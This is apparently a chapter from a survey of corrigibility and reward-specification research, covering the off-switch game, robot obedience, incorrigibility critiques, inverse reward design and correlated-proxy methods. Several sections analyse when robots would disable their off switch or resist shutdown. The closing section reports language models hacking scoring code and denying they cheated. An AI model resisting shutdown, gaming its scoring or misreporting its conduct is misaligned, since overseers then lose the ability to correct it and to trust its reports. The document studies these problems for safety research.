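Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, kept the switch but gave the robot a different goal. It tries to maximise the human's utility and does not know exactly what that is. The robot is considering one action, which is worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses her, for example by disabling the switch. It can tell her what it proposes and wait for her decision, or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff:

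| Robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

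A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when $U$ is negative. By the paper's Theorem 1, Δ is then never negative. If the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, Δ is positive and waiting is its single best move.

Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and Δ is 4. The robot is fairly confident that the action is good, but it still gains from her veto because she uses it only when the action is bad.

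If the human is replaced by a faulty switch that cuts the power at random 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. That is less than acting at once, so the robot should disable the switch. The rational human also turns the robot off 20% of the time, but the robot learns something about $U$ from her decision, which it can't from a random failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

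### When the human makes mistakes

If the human stops a good action with probability ε and allows a bad one with the same probability, waiting is worth 8(1 − ε) − 4ε = 8 − 12ε. This is better than acting at once only if ε is below 1/3.

The kind of mistake also matters. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) gave the human separate error rates for good and bad actions. In the example, waiting is better than acting if twice the rate at which she stops good actions, plus the rate at which she allows bad ones, is less than 1. Stopping good actions counts for more because they are much more common. A human who approves everything gives the robot no information, so waiting is worth the same as acting.

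They objected that the original paper treated the human as irrational, which standard game theory does not allow, and relied on convenient assumptions about beliefs and errors. They instead described an error-prone human as a rational one whose utility function is sometimes reversed. For any belief and any pattern of errors, the robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. The formula in their main theorem has a slip in its last term, but the proof gives the correct term. Their result extends the original one without overturning it. The work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local research meetings that MIRI sponsored.

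Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used the noisily rational human of the CIRL papers, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 0.1, she would allow the good action in the example 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the robot waits. With β = 0.05, waiting is worth 3.9 and the robot acts without her. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

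$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ measures how quickly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on $U$, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

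A robot that is completely certain about $U$ should wait for the human's decision only if she never errs, because she can tell it nothing new and might decide wrongly. Not waiting may be the right behaviour in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive safely, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Designers cannot make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be useless. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the method in capable systems, which have many options.

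### What came from MIRI

The off-switch question is older than MIRI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quoted a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined "turning off the power at strategic moments". They also cited Omohundro's 2008 argument that most goals give a machine a reason to preserve itself, and Russell's own remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

But they took the formal problem from MIRI. They described their model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues, and said the earlier work achieved indifference at best. They got a similar result in their own game by replacing the human's decision with a random event, as in the faulty switch above. For any fixed value of $U$, the value of waiting then falls between those of acting and shutting down, so it can equal but never beat the better of the two.

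The slides from Hadfield-Menell's June 2016 talk at MIRI's colloquium are stronger evidence. They quote all four parts of MIRI's definition of corrigibility, and several have the heading "The Shutdown Problem". He set aside penalties because they would require a list of every bad action, and indifference because it gives the agent no incentive to preserve its off switch. MIRI had made similar criticisms of both. He proposed treating the situation as a CIRL game instead. MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on preference specification* (2016) calls the talk a follow-up to the CIRL paper.

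The slides also state the three main results: that a rational human is enough to make the robot wait, that a robot with no uncertainty will wait only for a rational human, and the conditions under which a robot will wait for a noisy one. So the core of the work, like that of CIRL, existed before CHAI opened, although the finished paper acknowledges money from CHAI and Open Philanthropy. MIRI had announced its paper even earlier, in *New paper* (2014) on 18 October 2014, well before Russell's grant for the CIRL project began.

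Four years after the talk, Russell wrote in CHAI's progress report that the off-switch paper and its follow-up on obedience address incorrigibility "as previously defined by Soares et al." This is unusually direct evidence of MIRI's influence, because it comes from an academic who had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

MIRI had tried to repair an agent that takes its utility function for granted. The Berkeley group instead studied a robot that treats the human's decision as evidence about a utility function it does not know. The game covers much less than MIRI's definition, because the robot cannot build other machines or deceive the human, who always knows what the action is worth. By the November paper, "corrigible" meant only that an agent lets people switch it off.

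The solution was also a version of the quick fix that MIRI had rejected, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Theorem 1 assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ is sound and that the human's choice is informative. In MIRI's drug example, the programmers have given the agent the wrong rule for interpreting evidence, so its belief is unsound from the start. Most of the later argument was about how much the assumption of a sound belief matters.

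### When a robot should disobey

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty about what people want is assumed. A real robot would have to learn what people want from the orders they give it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell studied how a robot's obedience changes as it learns. They thanked Filan for comments on a draft.

In their model, the human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. They defined obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. They defined the "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward the robot earns compared with always obeying, so a robot can have an advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

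The household robot from the earlier example shows how this happens. Three mornings of coffee and one of tea left it 88% sure that its owner was a coffee lover. Suppose these choices were orders, and the robot has yet to carry out the last one, for tea. Bringing coffee has an expected value of 7.6 and bringing tea −7.6, so if the robot cannot ask her, it should bring coffee. This serves an owner who pressed the wrong button but annoys one who has changed her mind, a possibility the model excludes.

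Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows only correct orders. A human who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

They tested these ideas in simulations where the human cared about ten features of each action and the robot chose among ten actions at each step. The robot used a maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the preferences that make the orders so far most probable, ignoring prior beliefs. This is not quite the best method if the robot's model is perfect, but it has two safety advantages. First, the robot obeys the first order whenever any robot of this type would, because the best explanation of a single order is that the human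 wanted what she asked for. Second, the robot behaves the same way if it is wrong about how noisy people are, since that mistake changes only the estimated strength of their preferences and not the ranking of the actions.

Mistakes about what people care about are more serious. Suppose a robot thinks its owner either always prefers more coffee or always prefers less, and she orders a medium cup. Neither preference makes medium the best choice, so the robot will never bring one. In the simulations, a robot that lacked some relevant features obeyed less than it should and sometimes did worse than a fully obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it should but still did better than a fully obedient one. The researchers therefore advised designers to risk including too many features rather than too few.

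They also found a way for a robot to detect that it is missing features. It obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. A robot with the right features would almost always have obeyed, so if the robot finds that it often would not have, it should keep obeying. This recovered much of the reward lost to missing features.

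All the humans in these tests were programs with fixed preferences, so the results are weak evidence of how often real people give orders that a robot should ignore. Milli and colleagues wanted robots to err on the side of obedience for now. But Russell pointed out in 2020 that if disobedient machines perform better, companies competing on performance will tend to build machines that sometimes ignore their users.

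### If the robot's model is wrong

The strongest early criticism came from inside MIRI. Ryan Carey, a data scientist, joined as an assistant research fellow in September 2016, according to that month's MIRI newsletter. A year later, his paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) modified Milli's model to include a programming error. MIRI paid for the work, and Soares commented on drafts.

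In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which makes the risky action appear to be worth 2 or 54. Because this robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, no order can change its choice.

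The disaster happens in 5% of cases. Even if everything goes perfectly in the other 95%, the expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05, so people would do better without the robot. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot ignores that too. It treats the command as evidence about θ, and θ does not affect its actions.

Carey then made the robot shut down on command, regardless of what it had calculated. The human can order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but it fails if the robot can avoid the places where the command operates, because the faulty robot then goes around them. A large reward for shutting down prevents this, but also makes the healthy robots shut themselves down unnecessarily. With a simple form of utility indifference, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding it would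 even slightly lower its utility, but resists if avoiding it would even slightly raise it, for example because the robot could use the button's parts for something else.

Carey chose these numbers, and the game would have a positive value if the loss from the disaster were less than 29. But people install emergency switches mainly for rare, very harmful failures. Carey argued that a switch should still work when the rest of the program has serious errors, and that no designer could make a robot uncertain about everything that might matter.

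Milli's test for missing features does not solve the problem either. Suppose a robot's software treats making coffee with fresh milk and making it with sour milk as the same action. The owner always orders fresh milk. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but then serves sour milk forever. If it confused shutting down with another action in the same way, it could ignore the shutdown command permanently. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that the robot has a slight incentive to keep. He thought a CIRL system could probably include one, so he was not rejecting the Berkeley approach altogether.

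Yudkowsky made a more general objection on the website Arbital, called "the problem of fully updated deference". An uncertain robot defers because it expects to learn from people. As it learns, it has less to gain from deferring, and once it has taken in all the evidence it can get, it has no reason to defer. If it has misinterpreted that evidence, people will most need to stop it at that point.

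The robot's incentive to wait can shrink quickly as it becomes more certain. Suppose the robot in the worked example becomes 99% sure that its action is good, instead of 80%. Acting is now worth 9.7 and waiting for a rational human 9.9, so Δ falls from 4 to 0.2. At 80%, the robot would wait for anyone who erred less than a third of the time, but at 99% it will wait only for someone who errs less than 2% of the time, and few people are that reliable.

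If the robot's confidence is justified, this is harmless, since overruling it would usually be a mistake. The objection matters when the confidence is unjustified, and the theorem can't be used to tell the two cases apart because it takes the robot's belief as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation, which is that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

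CHAI conceded the main point. In 2020 Russell called the off-switch paper a "partial solution", because a robot with a wrong prior could become convinced it knew people's preferences perfectly and then resist shutdown. He still thought the paper had made the problem easier to discuss, since critics could now say which assumption they rejected. Carey's paper supports this view, because he makes his argument by changing one assumption in a Berkeley model and working out the consequences.

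Freedman and Gleave, both CHAI recruits, later criticized the result in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022). They found it highly sensitive to its assumptions, including the assumption that consulting the human carries no penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1, as it was when the robot asked about coffee and tea. The robot still waits when Δ is 4, but acts without consulting her when Δ is 0.2. Their work also gave some grounds for hope, since a robot that defers imperfectly may still defer when a mistake would be catastrophic. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

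### When the robot knows more

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the robot's action. This is least plausible for the advanced systems that motivated the work, which may have far more information than the people supervising them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption. All six authors, including Russell, were at CHAI.

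In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. She does not know which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

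| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The pair's expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth nothing on version 1.0, where she refuses, and 5 on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other plan does as well, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking even when the human is perfectly rational.

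If the assistant can tell her which code it has, she can make every decision herself, and the pair's expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers. The same is true if the human already knows everything the assistant knows, even if neither has complete information.

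Partial improvements in the user's knowledge or in communication can reduce her control over the assistant. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When she knows the full number, the best plan has it run one type of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control. In other games, the assistant defers less when it has less information or can send one more message. In one family of games, the extra message changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

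In these games, the user can learn from whether the assistant asks. If the assistant asks only about modern code, the user can infer from its question which code it has. More information or a larger vocabulary makes new plans possible, and the best of them may involve asking less often.

These plans give the human the highest expected payoff, but Garber and colleagues argued that the payoff in a model may leave out part of what people care about, so an assistant that bypasses its user to maximise it could do harm. They kept the other assumptions of the original game: both players want the same thing, asking is free, the human is rational, and there is only one round. Yudkowsky's objection concerns what happens over many rounds, which they left for later work. They also did not know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

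## Inverse reward design

Engineers usually give a robot a written reward function, which it maximises as if it were exactly right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should instead treat the function as evidence about what its designer wants, and rely on that evidence only in the kinds of situation where the designer tested it.

In their example, an engineer named Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths where it can. She tests it on dirt and grass, adjusts the reward function until the robot behaves well, and then deploys it somewhere that also has lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it. The function she wrote is the proxy reward, and what she wants is the true reward. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem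 of inferring the true reward from the proxy.

The lava accident is a "negative side effect", which happens when a reward omits something that matters. The paper also dealt with "reward hacking", in which a robot scores well without doing what the designer wanted. The dust-dumping vacuum cleaner does this, and so did a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the race.

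### The model

IRD is a short assistance game. Alice moves first by writing a proxy reward function for a training environment. The robot then acts in an environment she has not seen. The model assumes that Alice is noisily rational, like the people in the CIRL papers, so she is good but not perfect at choosing proxies.

Each route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of dirt cells and grass cells it crosses, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the weights Alice writes and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Then

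$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features the robot produces in training when it follows the proxy. A proxy is therefore likely in proportion to the exponential of the true reward it earns in training, and β sets how reliably Alice finds a good one. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_v)\,dv$$

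The integral runs over every proxy $v$ that Alice could have written, and $\phi_v$ is the behaviour that $v$ would have produced. Without dividing by this integral, a candidate that gives high reward to every route would seem to explain any proxy very well. Alice's choice supports a candidate only if her proxy does better under that candidate than the alternatives would have.

### Lava by hand

In this example, each dirt cell has a reward of −1. On the training map, the robot can reach the target over six dirt cells, or take a shortcut over two dirt cells and two grass cells. The true reward is either −1 or −3 for a grass cell and −10, 0 or +10 for a lava cell, with all six combinations equally likely at first. Alice can choose any of the six as her proxy, and she sets grass to −3 and leaves lava at 0.

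With this proxy, the robot takes the dirt route. If grass is worth −3, that is the better route, since its total reward is −6 and the shortcut's is −8. If grass is worth −1, the shortcut's total reward is only −4, and Alice has made a mistake. With β = 1, the probability that she writes this proxy is 29% if grass is worth −3 and 4% if it is worth −1. The robot calculates an 88% chance that grass is worth −3.

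The robot learns nothing about lava because the training map has none. It would have behaved the same way whatever reward Alice had written for lava, and it would have earned the same true reward whatever lava is really worth. Each of the three possible values for lava therefore keeps its probability of one third.

On the test map, the direct route crosses one lava cell and two dirt cells, and the way round has six dirt cells:

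| True value of a lava cell | Straight across | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | +8 | −6 |
| **Average** | **−2** | **−6** |
| **Worst** | **−12** | **−6** |

A robot that takes the proxy reward literally uses the middle row and drives across the lava. With inverse reward design (IRD), the robot plans for the worst reward that is still plausible, so it drives around the lava.

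The same reasoning handles reward hacking. Suppose two sensors recognise targets and always agreed in training. Alice's proxy gives 10 points for a signal from sensor A, but 10 points for sensor B, or 5 for each, would have produced the same behaviour in training. If a new cell sets off only sensor A, it could be worth 10, 5 or 0, while a cell that sets off both sensors is worth 10 in every case. The worst-case planner therefore goes to the cell that sets off both.

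### Computing the posterior

With six possible proxies, the calculation fits on a page. Real weights can take any value, so $\tilde Z(w)$ covers infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would have behaved. The robot also has to compute a new integral for every candidate $w$. Statisticians call such problems doubly intractable because both $\tilde Z(w)$ and the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1 are unknown.

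Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. "Sample-Z" draws a finite number of proxies at random, plans with each and adds up the results. "MaxEnt-Z" replaces the integral over proxies with one over routes:

$$Z(w) = \Bigl(\int \exp(w^{\top}\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\Bigr)^{\beta}$$

This reduces IRD to maximum-entropy IRL, the method the robot used in the CIRL grid experiment. The robot computes what it would have done in training under the proxy, treats that behavior as β identical expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. β is larger when Alice is assumed to be a more reliable designer.

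### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested IRD on a grid they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared Sample-Z and MaxEnt-Z, both with worst-case planning, with a robot that took the proxy literally, and counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot senses | Alice's proxy |
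|---|---|---|
| Side effect | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Random weights |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training and disagree about lava | Random weights |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava | A linear fit to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target |
| Classifier | A classifier's guess among dirt, grass and target | +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass |

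With clear indicators, the IRD robot reliably avoided side effects and reward hacking. It also did well with raw observations, even though neither Alice nor the robot had a concept of lava. Lava produced unfamiliar numbers, and many rewards that fitted the training map equally well would have penalised those numbers.

The classifier was much harder for every method. It forces each lava cell into a familiar category, and on most maps it has a fair chance of labeling at least one of them a target. The IRD robot then has to infer its uncertainty from labels that no longer show the cell was unfamiliar. This is a serious limitation because robots often sort what they see into known categories before evaluating it.

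No person designed a reward in these tests. The results show that IRD can protect a robot when its model of the designer is roughly right, but they don't show how well real designers fit that model.

### Choosing what to do when in doubt

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that worst-case planning "totally failed" when he first tried it, and that he took a long time to find out why. The cause was an arbitrary constant in each reward the computer sampled. The inference cannot determine this constant, because adding the same amount to every route's reward does not change which route is best.

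Suppose the sampled reward in which lava is worth −10 also adds 20 points to every route. That reward then gives 8 to the straight route and 14 to the way round, so it is no longer the worst case for either. The worst values become −2 for the straight route and −6 for the way round, so the robot takes the straight route through the lava.

The remedy is to pick a reference behaviour and make every sampled reward give it the same value. If the reference is the six-cell dirt route from training, the way round is worth 0 under every reward and the straight route is worth −6, 4 or 14, so the robot goes round. If the reference were the straight route, the way round would be worth 6, −4 or −14, and the robot would take the straight route through the lava. The robot falls back on the reference when it is unsure, and someone has to choose it because, as Hadfield-Menell put it, "you have to say what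 to do in that case".

The 2017 paper compared three references: the starting state, the robot's average behaviour in training, and the whole range of other routes. Average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map. The planner also did better when it could assume a different worst reward at every step. A small sample of rewards then needs only one bad value for each terrain, rather than a single reward that is bad for all of them.

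### Weak points and replies

Standard decision theory recommends maximising expected reward, and Filan asked why IRD does not. Hadfield-Menell answered that doing so would hardly differ from obeying the proxy. In the table above, the average value of lava is 0, so a robot that plans with averages treats lava as equally likely to be very good or very bad and drives straight across it. He justified the caution by saying that designers know surprises are more often catastrophic than wonderful, which the model leaves out. A prior with a long tail of bad outcomes would express this, but he thought it might be easier to change the planner. In that case, the inference identifies which values are uncertain, and the robot avoids them because of an assumption that the designer adds separately.

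The drawback is excessive caution. If the unknown terrain is really worth +10, the robot still goes around it and gets −6 instead of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. A household robot constantly meets unfamiliar objects and would get little done if it avoided them all. The researchers expected that robots would eventually have to use the posterior to decide what to ask their designers.

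Like CIRL, IRD fails if no candidate reward comes close to the true one. The paper's example was a robot that describes terrain by its colour on a screen. Yellow is an equal mixture of red and green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the amounts of red, green and blue, a yellow target must be worth exactly as much as red lava and green grass together, so no such reward can penalise both lava and grass and still make the target attractive.

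IRD also requires the robot to know where Alice tested it. Suppose the robot knows that grass is worth −3 but wrongly believes that the training map had the same lava shortcut as the test map. It will then interpret Alice's 0 for lava as a deliberate decision to let it cross. The probability it assigns to lava being worth −10 falls from one in three to about 0.25%, so if its planner draws a hundred samples, they will probably not include that value.

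Hadfield-Menell gave Filan two interpretations of the training environment. It can be a real place, such as a warehouse that a company fills with imitation living rooms to develop a tidying robot, and the company has a record of what was in it. It can also be a situation the designer imagines, and the robot then has to infer what she had in mind. The second interpretation applies to far more cases, but the paper's experiments cover only the first. Hadfield-Menell added that designers choose their test environments partly to communicate what matters to them, and that the model does not use this information.

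Filan also worried about predictability. He compared Emacs, a text editor that does exactly what he types, with Google, which guesses what he meant, and said he would like powerful AI systems to be more like Emacs. Hadfield-Menell replied that for complicated tasks "predictable means predictably bad", because nobody can specify everything in advance. He thought a designer could use the reference behaviour to restore some predictability.

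Other researchers have tried to prevent side effects without inferring rewards, for example by penalising a robot for changes it cannot undo. Hadfield-Menell and Alex Turner worked on a related method that penalises changes in how well the robot could pursue other goals. These methods and IRD prevent different accidents. Filan imagined lava that does the robot no harm but leaves it too hot for people to touch. A robot penalised only for changes it cannot undo might drive through the lava, since the robot will cool down again, while an IRD robot would tend to avoid the lava because nobody had specified its value.

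### Sources and authors

The original paper, "Inverse Reward Design", came from the labs of Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, where Hadfield-Menell and Milli had already worked on the obedience paper. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that after arguing for uncertainty in CIRL and the off-switch game, he and his colleagues wondered why AI researchers write reward functions at all. They decided that a written reward must contain a lot of information about the true one, and set out to find what kind of uncertainty about the true reward should remain.

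The "reward design problem" that IRD inverts came from a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. Singh was one of CHAI's founding co-investigators. The problem was which reward a designer should give to an agent with limited abilities, whereas IRD treats the designer as the one with limits. The inference resembles models of how people interpret language, in which a listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. The terms "negative side effect" and "reward hacking" came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper led by researchers at Google Brain.

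As with CIRL, effective altruist money helped pay for the work, but the paper cites nothing by MIRI. The funders were CHAI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the US Air Force's research office and the National Science Foundation.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

The next paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), included new researchers. Its joint first authors were Sören Mindermann and Rohin Shah, and its other authors were Adam Gleave and Hadfield-Menell. Shah and Gleave had ties to effective altruism, but the team worked on how to follow up with questions, a problem the 2017 paper had already raised.

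In their example, Alice is training an assistant to buy flights. She likes cheap ones, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in its training set, a $7 nonstop. The assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight while she is watching, so she forgets to penalise them, and it soon buys one. Ordinary IRD cannot correct this, because her final reward shows only which flight is best.

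In the active method, Alice sees a few reward functions and says which works best in training. Here she compares two that ignore layovers. One would make the assistant choose a $6 flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the $8 one reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Comparing inferior options can reveal much more than naming the best one, because five reward functions can be ranked in 120 ways but have only five possible winners.

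The computer chooses the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the true reward. It subtracts any uncertainty that comes from Alice's unreliability, since a question she would answer at random gives no information. The computer can also ask her to set the weights of one or a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the rest stay fixed. Small questions also take less computation, because $\tilde Z$ covers only the options offered.

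Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on simulated designers in two tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and moving around a grid of 20 attractive or unpleasant objects. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen ones, the assistant did better in new environments than ordinary IRD. Choosing the questions actively improved its performance further. Questions about simple linear rewards were enough to recover a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features, which partly answers the objection about linear rewards.

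They acknowledged that the method does not solve the lava problem. A suitable question can reveal how Alice feels about features that are present in training but never determine the winner. But if the training map has no lava, comparing behaviour on that map cannot reveal how she values lava. They suggested that the computer might choose the training environments too.

### One environment at a time

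Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used IRD to make the designer's job easier. An engineer normally looks for one reward that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. They let people write a separate reward for each environment and treated each as independent evidence about the true weights θ:

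$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

This time real people designed the rewards by moving sliders, thirty for grid maps and sixty for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. They took 51.4% less time on average than with the usual method, rated the process 84.6% easier, and produced rewards with 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the grid study, treating the usual single reward as evidence also worked better than taking it literally, which suggests that IRD's model of designers is partly accurate.

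The benefit was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two, the task was easy either way, and with all five, the designer faced the same trade-offs on every map. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

The researchers showed participants the route they wanted the robot to take. A real designer also has to choose the route, and may choose inconsistently from one environment to the next. The researchers' robot also planned with the average of its posterior, so it lost the original method's protection against lava.

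### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Later work on reward hacking has mostly kept the idea that a proxy is reliable only in familiar situations, but dropped the attempt to infer the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) defined familiar situations as those that arise under a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving, such as how people usually drive. They required a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward in those situations. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than following the base policy.

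In one of their simulations, the true goal is to shorten journeys and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

They proved a lower bound on the true reward $R$ that a policy π gains over the base policy $\pi_0$:

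$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

$J$ is the average reward a policy earns, $\tilde R$ is the proxy, and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. χ² measures how far π has moved away from the states and actions that the base policy usually visits. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the agent gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² is 2, it also gains at least 0.19 standard deviations of true reward. If χ² is 5, the bound is −0.43, and the agent may have made things worse. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained agents on the proxy minus a penalty for moving away. The true rewards were:

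| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot training (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tasks, though in the pandemic task it recovered little of the possible gain. These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

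*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) came closer to the original IRD planner. Its agent prepares for the worst reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. In the example above, the exact worst cases are a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.4, so the earlier bound was nearly tight. A state that the base policy never visits could be arbitrarily bad, which is the lava problem again. The agent should avoid such states, but Liu and colleagues found that agents trained by the earlier method still entered some of them because the network meant to detect unfamiliar states had too little training.

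They also worried about excessive caution, and reduced it by considering only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This helped when the features were the right ones, but helped less when the true reward depended on something else. Nine years after Lavaland, the trade-off between too much caution and too much trust in a list of features was still unresolved.

### Reward hacking in language models

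An IRD robot pursues its designer's true objective and lacks only information about it. The models examined in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) behaved differently. They exploited bugs in the scoring code, yet showed that they knew users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. In one of METR's tests, which Rogero's survey for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reproduced, a model hacked 80% of the time, and 95% of the time when the prompt told it to use only methods that the designer probably intended.

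The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores well on the proxy, even if the model could explain what the proxy was for. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. After the training, models exploited flawed instructions 32% to 170% more often. Telling models not to use a particular exploit, or letting them give up on an impossible task, reduced the rate, but not to zero.

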